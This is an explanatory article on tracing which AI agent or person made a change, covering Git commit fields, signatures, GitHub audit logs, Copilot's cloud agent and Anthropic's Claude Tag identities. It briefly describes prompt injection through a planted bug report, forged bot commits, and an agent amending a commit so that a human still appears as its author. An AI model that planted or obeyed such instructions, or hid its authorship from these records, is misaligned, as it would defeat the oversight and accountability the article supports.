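# Attributing the actions of AI agents: bot identities, audit logs and commit history

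## What a record of who made a change contains

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands and calling other software. Companies and individual programmers now let agents make changes to shared systems, such as submitting a bug fix, changing a setting in a cloud account, or updating rows in a customer database. Any action that changes something is called a write, and attribution means establishing which agent, person or program performed it. Attribution draws on records that several programs produce for their own purposes, and most of these kinds of records existed before AI agents.

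Computer security treats attribution as part of accountability. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines accountability as the requirement that an entity's actions be traceable to that entity and to no other. According to the glossary, this supports deterrence, fault isolation, intrusion detection, recovery afterwards, legal action, and non-repudiation, which means evidence that the actor cannot later deny. A second definition in the glossary refers to tracing activities to individuals who can then answer for them. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for a human user but differ for an agent, because a log may trace an action to a program, and somebody must still work out which person is responsible for that program.

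In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's concept for a project on the problem. NIST's call for comments (2026) included questions on the identification, authorization, auditing and non-repudiation of agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project would examine, among other things, logging that links an action to the nonhuman identity that performed it and to the human who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Today an investigator usually has to assemble these links from separate records.

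### From the agent's shell to the shared repository

A change to code leaves more of these records than most writes do. Programmers keep the history of their code with a program called Git. A developer or an agent edits files in a local copy of the repository (the project's files and their history), then makes a commit, which is a snapshot of the files with a short note attached. The commit stays on the local machine until someone pushes it to the shared copy on a hosting platform such as GitHub. On many teams, the change then goes into a pull request, a proposal that somebody else reviews before merging it into the main line of the code. Making a commit requires no password or network connection, and the platform checks who is connecting only when the push arrives.

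Suppose an agent working for a developer named Dana Reyes has fixed a bug in billing code. The two invented records below show the commit as Git might store it, with the long identifiers shortened, and a simplified version of the platform's log entry for the push.

```
tree 5b1e07c
parent e83a9d2
author Dana Reyes <dana@example.com> 1793181600 +0000
committer Dana Reyes <dana@example.com> 1793181600 +0000

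Fix rounding in invoice totals

Co-authored-by: build-agent <build-agent@example.com>
```

```
time         2026-10-28 10:04:12 UTC
action       git.push
actor        build-agent
access type  SSH key
key hash     k7Qe...
```

The commit lists Dana as its author, but the account that pushed it was build-agent. Nobody has forged anything, and Git reports no conflict because the commit format has no field for the account that pushes. According to Git's handbook, a commit contains a pointer to the snapshot, the author and committer with their timestamps, a blank line and the message.

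A Git commit has an author field for whoever wrote the change and a committer field for whoever recorded it. Git fills in both without checking either. According to the manual page for Git's commit command, it takes the values from environment variables (settings that apply to a single command or session), then from its configuration files, and failing those, from the computer's user name and host name. Git accepts any text apart from a few reserved characters, and the name "has no effect on authentication", according to the manual. The two timestamps come from the same kind of variable, so a commit's date is no more reliable than its author field.

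An agent that runs Git commands on a developer's machine therefore uses the developer's name unless somebody arranges otherwise. Poehnelt's *Agent Identity for Git Commits* gives the usual remedy, which is to set the author and committer variables to a bot's name when the agent commits, and to make the agent push with a separate SSH key (a key file that replaces a password) belonging to the bot's own account. A commit like Dana's results when a team sets up the key but forgets the variables. A team that sets only the variables gets the opposite mismatch, with the bot's name in the commit and Dana's account in the push record.

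GitHub's display can make the field look more reliable than it is. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that the site links a commit to a user by matching the email address in the commit to one on an account. An address that someone typed can therefore become a link to a real profile. The match doesn't give that user access to the repository, and it isn't evidence that they ever touched it. In 2026, attackers exploited this by committing under the name of a well-known bot.

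The fields are harder to change after the commit is made. Git identifies every commit by a checksum of its contents, so altering one letter of the author's name produces a new commit with a different identifier, and anyone who kept the old identifier can notice. But a person or an agent can replace the commit. Git's amend option builds a new commit in place of the latest one and, by default, keeps the original author. If an agent amends a commit that Dana wrote herself, the result may contain code she has never seen and still name her as the author. A force push then overwrites the shared branch with the new version.

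The last line of Dana's commit message does mention the agent. It is a trailer, which Git's documentation describes as a line resembling an email header at the end of an otherwise free-form message. Many coding tools add a "Co-authored-by" trailer automatically, but whoever writes the message can add or delete one. A person who merges the work can also lose the trailer by accident, because a squash merge combines several commits into one with a new message that may not include the old trailers.

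Trailers and similar phrases in commit messages are weak evidence of agents' work, but they make up nearly all the public evidence there is. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched the histories of 7,643 repositories for signs of AI agents in the commits that published security advisories cite, most of them fixes. They found 448 advisories with a direct attribution to an agent, and in 447 of these the evidence was in the commit message. Only four had a known bot's name in the author or committer field, and the researchers matched the text of the name without checking the account behind it. They excluded another 29 advisories because the trailers credited one of two human contributors called Devin, which is also the name of a coding agent. In 31 of the 448, the message had only a phrase such as "AI-assisted", which doesn't identify the agent. Segal and colleagues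 describe all of this evidence as declaration rather than verified authorship. They treat their count as a lower bound, since an agent may leave no trace.

A commit signature is the first part of the record that depends on a secret. The committer's machine signs the commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly this content. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* recommends signing because Git lets people set the author and committer themselves. GitHub labels commits with a valid signature "Verified".

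The label proves only that a certain key signed the commit. By default Git uses the committer's key, so the signature is not evidence of who the author was. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, when the author and committer differ and the author has turned on a stricter display option called vigilant mode, the label becomes "Partially verified", because the signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author". Without that option, the commit shows as "Verified". A signature also can't distinguish a person from a program that uses the person's key. If Git is set to sign every commit automatically and Dana's key is unlocked, an agent working in her terminal will produce commits with her valid signature.

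GitHub checks a commit's signature when the commit arrives and stores the result permanently, so the commit stays "Verified" even after the key expires or its owner revokes it. The "rebase and merge" option produces unsigned commits, because GitHub writes a modified copy of each original commit and does not have the contributor's private key to sign it.

The push itself leaves a different kind of record, because the platform logs what it observed. It identifies the account from the caller's credential and files the event under that account. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a list that ties pushes, merges, force pushes and branch deletions to authenticated users. Owners of an organisation can see a fuller record in its audit log. Going by the field lists in GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, a typical entry includes the time, the action,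 the acting account, the type of credential, a hash of the token and the name of the client software. GitHub has also added fields for agents. Editing a commit doesn't change these entries, and a force push only adds another.

An audit log entry proves that someone presented a working credential for the account at that moment. If a thief pushes code with a copied token, the log correctly records the push but attributes it to the victim. According to a course text from Tampere University, log mechanisms do not necessarily achieve non-repudiation, because a log may protect its stored entries well even though someone manipulated them before they were logged.

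None of these records contains the request that set the agent to work. An investigator needs the session log for that, which is the record of one agent run with its instructions, tool calls and outputs. The software that runs the agent writes this log, either on the developer's machine or on the servers of the company that provides the agent. Dana, malware running under her account and often the agent itself can edit a log in her home folder, so a copy that the agent's credentials cannot reach is much better evidence. A good session log can show that Dana asked for the rounding fix at 9:58 and that the agent ran a commit command two minutes later. The investigator still needs something the records share, such as the commit's identifier in the command's output, to connect that run to the commit and push, because a matching time only suggests a connection.

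### What the agent logs in with

Since the platform records each write under the account the credential belongs to, the choice of credential determines which name an investigator finds. The most common credential is an access token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act as the account it belongs to. Agents generally have one of four credential arrangements.

| What the agent holds | Name in the log | What the name leaves open |
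|---|---|---|
| A person's own token or key | The person | Whether the person or the agent acted |
| The token or key of a shared machine account | The machine account | Which of several agents acted, and for whom |
| A GitHub App token | The app's bot name, or a user's name when the app acts on that user's behalf | Who asked for the work, if the app acted as itself |
| A service account's credential | The service account | Which agent or scheduled job used it, and for whom |

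Machine accounts, GitHub Apps and service accounts are all bot identities, meaning accounts or registrations that belong to a program rather than a person. A machine account is an ordinary user account that a team sets aside for automation. A GitHub App is a registered program with its own name, its own permissions and short-lived tokens. Service accounts serve the same purpose in company systems such as data warehouses and cloud platforms. A write to one of these systems may not leave anything like a commit, with an author line and a message, so the only records of it may be the platform's log and the agent's session log.

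*Each AI Agent Gets Its Own GitHub Identity*, a post by Agent Paaru, describes one programmer's move from the first arrangement to the third. The programmer ran several agents on a home server with a personal token, SSH key and email address, so every commit the agents made looked like the programmer's own. The programmer then created a separate GitHub App for each agent, with access to a single repository and tokens that expire after an hour, and removed the personal credentials from the server. The programmer also changed the machine's default Git name to a string beginning "UNCONFIGURED", so that any commit made outside the new arrangement would stand out.

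The app's token controlled whether a push went through but did not set the commit's author, so the programmer had to enter the bot's name and email address in Git by hand. The address at first contained the wrong number, and GitHub accepted the commits but showed them without the bot label. The post describes the label as a mark on verified commits, which seems to claim too much. Under GitHub's rules, a bot's commit counts as verified only if the request authenticates as the app and contains no custom author or committer details, and these commits contained such details. The label probably appeared after the correction because the email address then matched the bot's. The change therefore improved the audit log and permissions more reliably than the commit history, despite the post's emphasis on the latter.

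### Detection, recovery and accountability

When someone has stolen an agent's credential or misused the agent, the system's operators use attribution in three ways, each relying on different records.

Detection means noticing writes that do not fit an account's normal behaviour. If Dana and her agent share a token, normal behaviour includes work at any hour, across all her projects, from two or more kinds of client software. An account that belongs to one agent with one job has a much narrower pattern, so it is easier to spot a push from an unfamiliar client or a burst of changes when nobody has given the agent a task. Detection does not require identifying who acted; according to the Tampere text, intrusion detectors need not trace an action to a unique actor, since their purpose is to find the attack.

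Recovering from a leak means finding every affected write and cutting off access. To make the search possible, the log can safely store a hash of each token, a fingerprint from which nobody can practically work out the token itself. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced hashes for the tokens and keys behind Git activity. An administrator who learns of a leak can compute the leaked token's hash and search the log for everything done with it, as GitHub's *Identifying audit log events performed by an access token* explains. If the token was Dana's own, the results mix the thief's writes with hers and her agent's, and revoking the token stops her work as well. With an app's one-hour tokens, any single leak does less damage, but a day of activity is spread over many hashes. If the thief stole the private key that issues those tokens, the administrator has to search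 by the app's name instead.

This kind of search has to be done quickly. According to the GitHub documentation from Splunk, whose software collects logs from other systems, the log interface keeps Git events (clones, fetches and pushes) for seven days and by default returns other audit data for the past three months. A team that discovers a theft after two weeks and has not been exporting its logs may have no record of which account pushed what. It still has the commits, but the names on them are free text. Poehnelt recommends filtering the history by the bot's name to list all automated changes. This works for routine housekeeping, but after a compromise it finds only the commits whose maker chose to use that name. Filtering by the "Verified" label is no better, because revoking a stolen signing key does not remove the label from commits that GitHub has already checked.

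Accountability means naming the people responsible for a write, and with an agent there may be three: the initiator, who asked for the task; the approver, who reviewed and accepted the result; and the owner, who set up the agent and decided what it could access. The approver is usually the easiest to find, since the platform records a merge under the account that performed it. The owner can be found by checking who registered the app or administers the service account. The initiator may appear only in the session log, unless the system uses delegation, in which the agent acts for a person and the record names both. Segal and colleagues want security advisories to have a structured field for some of this information, which would separate generating a fix from reviewing and testing it and identify the human maintainer who accepted the change.

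Any of the three can be missing. An agent with permission to push directly to the main branch has no approver, and an agent that runs on a nightly schedule has no initiator except whoever wrote the schedule, perhaps a year earlier. The record can also be ambiguous when an agent uses a person's token. Dana can say that the agent made the change, and nobody can confirm or disprove it from the audit log alone.

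## GitHub Copilot's coding agent: a bot as the author and a person as co-author

GitHub's own coding agent leaves less room for that kind of dispute, because it commits under a bot's name and adds the name of the person who gave it the task. It is part of Copilot, GitHub's family of AI programming tools, and runs on GitHub's servers rather than a developer's machine. GitHub first called it Copilot coding agent and now calls it Copilot cloud agent. A developer assigns it an issue (a bug report or request on the project's page) or mentions @copilot in a comment on a pull request. The agent edits the code in a temporary environment, pushes its commits to a single branch and, for a new task, opens a draft pull request.

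The commit below comes from *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, a thread on the Python developers' forum. A contributor to CPython, the standard implementation of Python, had let the agent attempt a bug fix. The email addresses are left out, the date is reformatted, and the identifiers, message and web address are shortened.

```
commit c4c841f0...
Author: copilot-swe-agent[bot] <...>
Date:   2026-03-22 13:42:31 +0000

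    Improve error messages [...]

    Co-authored-by: csm10495 <...>
    Agent-Logs-Url: [...]/csm10495/cpython/sessions/48a4582d-...
```

The agent is the author and the person is the co-author, the reverse of Dana's commit to the billing code. The last line is a trailer that GitHub had introduced two days earlier, on 20 March 2026, in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. It links the commit to the session log, and GitHub calls it a "permanent link". The path in the address shows that the log belongs to the contributor's own copy of CPython, not to the main project. *Managing agent sessions*, also from GitHub, says that anyone with access to a repository can see the cloud agent's sessions there, and that users can archive sessions but not delete them. A reader of CPython's history would therefore need continued access to the contributor's copy to see the log.

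GitHub lists whoever assigned the issue or requested the change as the co-author, so the co-author can change from one commit to the next. If Dana starts a pull request and a colleague later asks the agent to revise it, the commits should have different co-authors.

### Tracing a suspicious pull request

The platform's audit log holds a second account of the same work. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains that the owner of an enterprise account can enter the filter "actor:Copilot" to see agent activity from the past 180 days. Four fields matter most. They appear in this invented entry, along with the actor and the time:

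```
created_at        2026-10-28 10:31:07 UTC
actor             Copilot
action            pull_request.create
actor_is_agent    true
agent_session_id  7c41d0e2-...
user              dana-reyes
```

The `action` field gives the type of event, and `actor_is_agent` marks the actor as an AI agent. The `agent_session_id` field identifies the run that caused the event, and `user` identifies the initiator, neither of which can be determined from a bot's name alone.

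Suppose this pull request was meant to correct a date format, but a reviewer notices that it also edits a workflow file. Workflows are scripts that GitHub runs automatically when code changes, and they may have access to passwords and keys. By default, workflows do not run on the agent's changes until a person with write access clicks a button to allow them. The reviewer should therefore check immediately whether anyone clicked it, because if someone did, the edited script could already have done harm.

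The reviewer can then start from the commits, opening each one, noting the co-author and following the link to the session log. The log includes the prompts, the agent's reasoning, the tools it used and the files it changed, so the reviewer can look for the step that edited the workflow file and what the agent read just before it. The log may show that Dana asked for the edit in a follow-up message, or that the agent got the idea from text in the issue.

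Next, someone with access to the audit log finds the entry for the pull request and compares its user field with the co-author line. A mismatch would be a warning, because the platform wrote the log entry and a commit message is only text. GitHub's *What are audit logs?* explains that the investigator has to set a date range to see entries older than the default three months. The session ID connects the pull request entry to others from the same run, such as review requests and comments. The number in the log link has the same format as the session ID and is probably the same number. Even if it is not, the repository, the person and the time should be enough to match the link to the audit log entries.

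Code that the session pushed is harder to find through the log. GitHub's event reference lists the actor_is_agent field for opening a pull request, requesting a review, commenting on code and submitting a review, but for a push it lists neither that field nor a session ID. Push events also do not appear in the log's web view, so an administrator has to export them or request them through the API within the seven days that GitHub keeps them. The restriction on the agent's access makes up for much of this. Each session can push to only one branch, either a new one whose name begins with "copilot/" or the branch of the pull request where someone mentioned the agent, so that branch's history should contain all the code that the session pushed.

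If Dana's account looks compromised, the investigator also needs to see her other sessions. GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026) announced filters by initiating user, repository and status. The enterprise-wide list they apply to covers only the last 24 hours, according to GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*. For older sessions, the investigator has to return to the audit log or look through each repository's session list.

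### Commits without signatures until April 2026

For the agent's first year, anyone could have typed a header like the one above. *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, a blog post from June 2025, demonstrates this with a pull request containing a commit that appears to come from Copilot. The blogger made it by copying the agent's name and email address from an earlier commit. The post cites the missing "Verified" label as evidence that the commit is fake, but the agent's real commits also lacked the label, so its absence could not distinguish fake commits from real ones.

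The blogger noticed the problem because their organisation required signatures on every commit. The agent could not sign its commits, although Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating software dependencies, did sign its own. There was no way to exempt the agent alone, so the blogger had to switch the rule off before accepting its work. The blogger recommends relaxing the requirement, arguing that code review and security testing matter more and that GitHub signs the final merge anyway. The last argument is weak for attribution, because a signature on the merge shows that GitHub combined the branches but does not establish who wrote the commits in them.

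By November 2025, GitHub was automatically disabling the agent in repositories whose rules it could not follow. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) describes how an administrator can exempt the agent from chosen rules that people still have to follow. Teams could then keep requiring people to sign their commits, but if they exempted the agent from that rule, nobody could verify its commits from the commits alone.

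The agent has signed every commit since 3 April 2026, when GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced the change. It can now work in repositories that require signed commits without an exemption. Signing also makes the trailers better evidence, because nobody can alter the co-author or the log link in a signed commit without invalidating the signature. The CPython commit was made twelve days before the change, so it lacks this protection.

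A missing label is therefore normal on a Copilot commit from before April 2026, but on a later one it is a reason for suspicion unless a rebase merge has stripped the signature. Investigators should date the commit from the pull request or the push record, not from the commit's timestamp. A valid label does not prove that the content is harmless, and the 2026 attacks covered later include misuse of the label.

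### Gaps in the session record

A log entry includes the session ID only when an agent session caused the event. An entry without one can still show that Copilot acted and who triggered it, but the investigator can't use it to go directly to the instructions or the agent's other actions in that run.

After the audit log's 180-day retention period, a team that has not copied the log elsewhere has to rely on the pull request, the commits and the session log. GitHub recommends continuously sending the audit log to a separate security monitoring system. The trailer is useful here because it lasts as long as the commit. If a squash merge has dropped the trailer from the main branch, the investigator has to find the original pull request and look for the link there.

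Fewer customers can get copies of the exchanges between people and the agent. GitHub announced in July that enterprises could send prompts, responses and tool calls to their own monitoring systems, or request the last 48 hours of them on demand (*Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). At first, this was only for enterprises with managed accounts, which the company creates and controls. The documentation from late November 2026 also lists enterprises that keep their data in a region of their choice as eligible, and still describes the feature as a preview. Other customers can only read individual session logs on the site. An administrator has to switch the feed on, so it can't be used to investigate an incident from the month before that.

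The streamed records can also be hard to connect to commits. Each contains a user ID, a time, a request identifier and the text of the request or response, which GitHub cuts if the record would exceed one megabyte. The listed fields do not include a session ID or a repository, so an investigator may have to search the text or match users and times to connect a prompt to a commit. The session ID in the audit log avoids this kind of guesswork.

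Even a complete record of the session may not settle who was responsible for the agent's behaviour. Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in text an AI system will read. If an outsider writes a bug report containing such instructions and Dana assigns it to Copilot, the log will correctly identify Dana as the initiator, although the harmful request came from someone else. GitHub limits this risk by letting only people with write access start the agent, withholding comments from anyone else, and removing hidden text, such as notes that a web page would not display. These protections don't check whether a visible sentence in a bug report is an honest request. An investigator therefore has to check who wrote and edited the issue before blaming the person in the user field.

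The term "initiator" applies even more loosely to automations, which are Copilot tasks that run on a schedule or in response to an event, without a person starting each one. GitHub attributes their work to whoever created the automation. By default, automations ignore events from people without write access, but an administrator can change that. A stranger's bug report may then trigger a run without the creator knowing at the time. Naming the creator is reasonable, since they decided what the automation may do, but the name then identifies an owner rather than someone who requested the particular change.

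### What a bot author breaks

The CPython contributor had gone to the forum because the pull request was stuck. Many open-source projects require a contributor licence agreement (CLA), a contract in which the contributor grants the project rights to the code, and a program checks whether each pull request's contributors have signed one. The contributor suspected that sharing credit with Copilot had interfered with the check. Someone involved in reviewing CPython's code looked at the commits and found the cause. The program checks only the author field and ignores co-author lines, so it looked for an agreement signed by copilot-swe-agent[bot] and reported that the user had not signed, even though the person directing the agent had.

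The contributor was uneasy about removing the agent's name, because it did not seem transparent, but got past the check by rewriting the commits without it and force-pushing them. The reviewer called this the right solution for the time being and thought the project could improve the program. The reviewer could still open the original commit, but only until GitHub deletes commits that no branch uses. To pass a check meant to establish legal responsibility, the contributor had discarded a working link to the session log.

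Other people in the thread had no objection to a human author. One argued that the author should be someone who can answer for the code, and that an agent has no more claim to authorship than any other tool. This is right for a licence agreement, but the bot's name and the log link are more useful to someone investigating a compromise, because they show how the code came about. A Git commit has only one author field, so a project that insists on a human author needs to record the agent elsewhere.

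Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request's description. Its policy, announced in April 2026, also bans AI co-authors and commit trailers such as "assisted-by". The project's steering committee explained that an AI cannot sign the contributor license agreement (CLA) and that companies could use the trailers to advertise that Kubernetes endorses their products. The project's CLA check also began to cover co-authors, which it had previously skipped by mistake, so Copilot would fail the check as either author or co-author.

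In *Updates to the AI usage policy*, Burns (2026) objected to the work this creates. A developer who uses Copilot on a Kubernetes issue has to put their own name on Copilot's commits, close its pull request and open another. Burns, who works at GitHub's owner Microsoft, called this "busywork" and proposed letting a person accept the agreement by commenting on the agent's pull request instead. This design seems better because it would give the lawyers a responsible human and leave the bot's commits intact. Under the current policy, the disclosure stays on GitHub, so someone who later examines a copy of the Git history will not see it.

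A project can also exempt the bot from the check. The Linux Foundation's *Allowlisting Bots to Skip CLA* describes this for EasyCLA, the service that Kubernetes uses. EasyCLA can recognise an exempt bot by its GitHub login, email address or name, and the instructions mention Copilot as a bot whose login may be missing. An exemption based only on the name or email address would be easy to abuse, because anyone could put the bot's name and address in their own commits and contribute without signing the agreement.

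The agent's name can be hard to get right. In *collab*, a change to the code editor Zed, Evers dealt with a CLA check that kept failing after the developers had added Copilot to its list. GitHub identified the agent as copilot-swe-agent[bot] in some places and as copilot in others. An investigator who searches the audit log for the name used in the commits may also find nothing, because the log's filter uses "Copilot".

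### Who can approve the agent's work

Making the bot the author could also have weakened code review. Many teams require at least one approval before a merge, and GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests. If Dana asks Copilot for a change, the bot is the author of the pull request, so without a further rule she could approve it and merge code that no other person had read.

GitHub prevents this by treating the initiator much like an author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the initiator's approval does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve. According to an earlier version of GitHub's instructions, the initiator can still submit an approval, so the page may show one that does not count. The cloud agent cannot approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own drafts as ready for review. The creator of an automation cannot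 approve its pull requests either. But if the repository does not require approvals, Dana can merge the agent's work alone.

Two changes to Copilot code review, a separate feature in which an AI comments on pull requests, complicated the arrangement in the late summer of 2026. On 27 August, GitHub (2026) extended the feature's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including the cloud agent. Five days later, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that the reviewer could give approvals that count toward the required number. This option is off by default, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval as they do a human's.

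The September announcement does not exclude code that Copilot wrote from approval by Copilot's reviewer. So in a repository that requires one approval and has the feature on, it appears that Dana could request a change, Copilot could write it, Copilot's reviewer could approve it, and Dana could merge it. The records would correctly name everyone involved, but Dana would be the only human. Administrators who want a second person to look at sensitive code can leave the feature off or limit the file paths that Copilot may approve. They can also check how often this has happened by using the actor_is_agent field in the log entry for each submitted review.

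## Claude Tag: an agent with its own accounts in a company's systems

Copilot's coding agent works on one platform, so GitHub can put the bot and the initiator in the same log entry. Claude Tag, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, works across a company's chat, code and databases, so records of its actions are spread across separate logs. People use it in Slack, a workplace chat service that divides conversations into channels. Anyone in a channel can type @Claude and a request, and the agent does the work and replies in a thread under the original message. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced the product for business customers on 23 June, and it was still in public beta in December.

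Claude Tag has its own account in each system it uses, a model Anthropic calls agent identity. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, by the engineer Noah Zweben, the agent posts Slack messages as the Claude app, opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App, and queries the company's data warehouse through a service account that an administrator has set up.

### Why the agent does not act as the user

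Most AI assistants use the login of the person they are working for, and Zweben gives two reasons why this doesn't work in a shared channel. The first is that agents now keep working after that person has logged off. According to Zweben, the length of task that an agent can reliably finish alone has doubled roughly every four months. Agents also schedule tasks for later or respond to events long after the original request. If Claude used Dana's login for a report it runs every Monday, the warehouse log would show Dana at work during her holiday.

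The other reason is that several people may direct the agent at once. In Zweben's example, three engineers and a product manager are debugging together in a channel, and no one person's permissions would be the right ones to use every time. *AI Agent Access Control*, from the identity software company Curity, accepts both reasons but argues that large companies need more than Anthropic provides. It adds that permissions tied to whoever is present would change as people came and went, which attackers could exploit.

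In direct messages, Claude still acts through the person's own account, and connected systems record the results under that person's name. Pull requests are an exception. The Claude GitHub App opens them for both direct messages and channels, so the app's name on a pull request doesn't show which of the two it came from.

### Separate identities and keys the agent never holds

Each private channel gets its own Claude identity, and what Claude learns there stays in that channel. The public channels in a workspace share one identity. An administrator chooses each identity's repositories, tools and keys. For example, a general channel might have a key that can only read the data warehouse, while the data team's private channel has one that can also write to it. Claude cannot access code in the legal department's channel unless someone has granted it access there.

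Separate identities can still share a name in some logs. Administrators can group keys and repositories into a "bundle", as Anthropic calls it, and apply it to many channels. The warehouse then records all of those channels' work under the same service account. The company Pluto Security recommends account names that stand out in a log, such as "claude-tag-github". Creating one account per sensitive channel, with the channel in its name, would be better still for attribution.

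GitHub doesn't allow for this, because Claude's requests there always come from the same app. According to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*, supplying a different token doesn't change that. Commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that GitHub's audit log therefore cannot distinguish one channel's Claude from another's, according to the blogger's notes *Claude Tag*. The log does show the same name for every channel, but if Claude opened a pull request, an investigator can find the channel by following the pull request's link to the Slack thread it came from.

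Claude runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Anthropic hosts and builds separately for each thread. The sandbox holds none of the company's keys. When Claude sends a request to the warehouse, the request first goes to a checkpoint called Agent Proxy, which compares the destination with the administrator's rules. If a rule assigns a key to that destination, the proxy takes the key from a separate store and attaches it as the request leaves. If the rules permit the destination but assign it no key, the request goes out without one. The proxy blocks all other requests. GitHub traffic passes through a separate proxy.

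This makes the service account's name stronger evidence that Claude took an action. An attacker who plants instructions in a document may get Claude to misuse its access to the warehouse, but Claude cannot reveal the key, because it has never seen it. Entries under the account should therefore come from Claude's sessions, unless the administrator kept a copy of the key or gave it to another program.

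### Following a change back to the request

Anthropic describes logging on both sides of that checkpoint. It records scheduled tasks, changes to Claude's memory and network calls that use the agent's keys, and each connected system logs the same work under the service account. Suppose someone notices that 212 customers in the warehouse have the wrong country. The warehouse's log might contain this invented entry:

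```
time        2026-11-18 15:22:40 UTC
account     claude-support
statement   UPDATE customers SET country = 'AT' ...
rows        212
```

The entry shows that the write came through Claude's account and, if only one channel uses that account, which channel the request came from, but not who asked. The investigator can check Anthropic's list of network events for calls to the warehouse at 15:22, but Anthropic describes the export of that list as "best effort", and a request can go through without leaving an entry in it. On the Enterprise plan, a company that has turned on Anthropic's Compliance API can read the session transcripts, which include the prompts, the tool calls and their results. Searching them for the UPDATE statement should find the right session. Without the transcripts, the investigator has to read the channel's threads from that afternoon.

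A thread can contain several people's requests, because each thread has one session and anyone in the channel can continue it. If Dana asked for a list of customers with no country and a colleague replied that Claude should fill in the missing countries, the colleague initiated the write, although Dana's name is at the top of the thread. Any script Claude wrote to make the change may be gone, since Anthropic discards the sandbox after a thread goes quiet. Only what Claude posted, pushed to a branch or left in the transcript survives.

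When Anthropic launched Claude Tag, it told customers that administrators could view a log of everything Claude had done and who had requested each task. Anthropic now says in its audit documentation that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked." A customer has to assemble that information from the sources above and should test the procedure before an incident, especially if it lacks access to the transcripts.

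Anyone in a channel can ask Claude to set up a routine, a task that runs later or on a schedule with the channel's access rather than its creator's. Anthropic's activity page shows who created each routine. But Claude can also start work that nobody requested, so some writes have no initiator. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, one engineer posts a theory about a fault and another posts evidence. Claude reads the two messages together and begins an investigation, though neither engineer has mentioned Claude. If that investigation led to a write, the most accurate record would identify the messages that prompted the investigation and leave the initiator blank.

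### Cutting off one identity

A separate identity is most useful when the company needs to stop the agent. If Claude had worked through employees' logins, an administrator would have to pick out its actions from dozens of user accounts and decide which to suspend. With agent identity, the administrator disables the identity, and Claude loses access to every system where that identity applied, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Tag gives AI agents independent identities* (2026) explains. Employees can keep working under their own accounts.

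*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues that a quick response matters more with agents than with people. It cites the Ponemon Institute's finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. An agent works so fast that even a response measured in days would be too slow.

When an administrator disables a private channel's identity, Claude stops working in that channel only. Disabling the shared identity stops Claude in all of the workspace's public channels. Both steps stop only Claude, so if a thief has copied a data warehouse key from somewhere else, the key will keep working until someone revokes it in the warehouse itself.

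Anthropic's federated access avoids stored keys. The customer's cloud platform or gateway accepts a signed token that lasts ten minutes, so there is no long-lived key to copy. According to Anthropic, nobody can revoke a token before it expires. When an administrator removes a gateway, Claude stops using it immediately, but a token already issued stays valid for up to ten minutes. When an administrator removes a cloud role, Claude stops using it within about a minute, but any temporary credential the cloud platform has already issued lasts until it expires. Agent Proxy holds these credentials, so they are hard to misuse from outside.

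The tokens also identify the agent more precisely than the GitHub App does. Each contains the customer's organisation ID and an ID for the agent in one Slack channel, and a gateway can log both. But the same issuer signs the tokens of every Claude Tag customer. A gateway that checked the signature but not the organisation ID could accept another company's Claude, and a log that recorded only "Claude" wouldn't show the mistake. The token carries "no claims about the person behind the request", so it doesn't identify the initiator either.

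Cutting off access does not reverse what the agent has done. Someone still has to list the changes it made in each system and decide which to undo. Searching by account name leaves out employees' own work, but the results also include all the legitimate work the agent did for every channel that shares the account.

### Service accounts and human credentials at Anthropic

Clinton places Anthropic's own agents near the two ends of a spectrum. At one end is the service account, which has a single purpose, only the permissions it needs and no person's identity attached. At the other end, an agent uses the credentials of an employee who is at the keyboard, as with Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, and that employee is accountable for the outcome. In between, an agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems that the person isn't watching. Clinton argues that accountability becomes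 ambiguous in these cases and that this is how incidents become impossible to explain.

The argument is convincing for the middle of the spectrum, since a log entry with Dana's name can't prove that Dana knew about the write. It is less convincing for Claude Tag, which Clinton places with the service accounts. A program that does one job for the business has an obvious owner, but Claude Tag does whatever the people in a channel ask, and its account name doesn't show who asked. The service account shows that an agent acted, but the company still has to decide whether the person who asked, the administrator who granted the access or the reviewer should be responsible for the result. A token that names both the agent and the person could also remove much of the ambiguity in the middle of the spectrum.

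As of July 2026, an internal system similar to Claude Tag wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted in pull requests, according to Clinton. The June announcement put the figure at 65% for the product team's code. Clinton considers this safe mainly because the agent works in temporary machines that are separate from the company's production keys, and a person reviews the code before it is merged. Searching for the bot's name would be of little use, since it would match about half of the new code. An investigator would need the Slack thread or the session to narrow the search.

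### An agent that asked another agent for a fix

The incident-response agent in Clinton's article is a service account that opens a Slack channel when a production system fails, brings in the right people and keeps the record. Anthropic gave it read-only access to production logs, access to Slack and the ability to draft a document for the review afterwards. It could create new documents and messages but could not edit or delete anything, and a central security log recorded its every action. The worst outcome the security team could think of was a few mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted channel.

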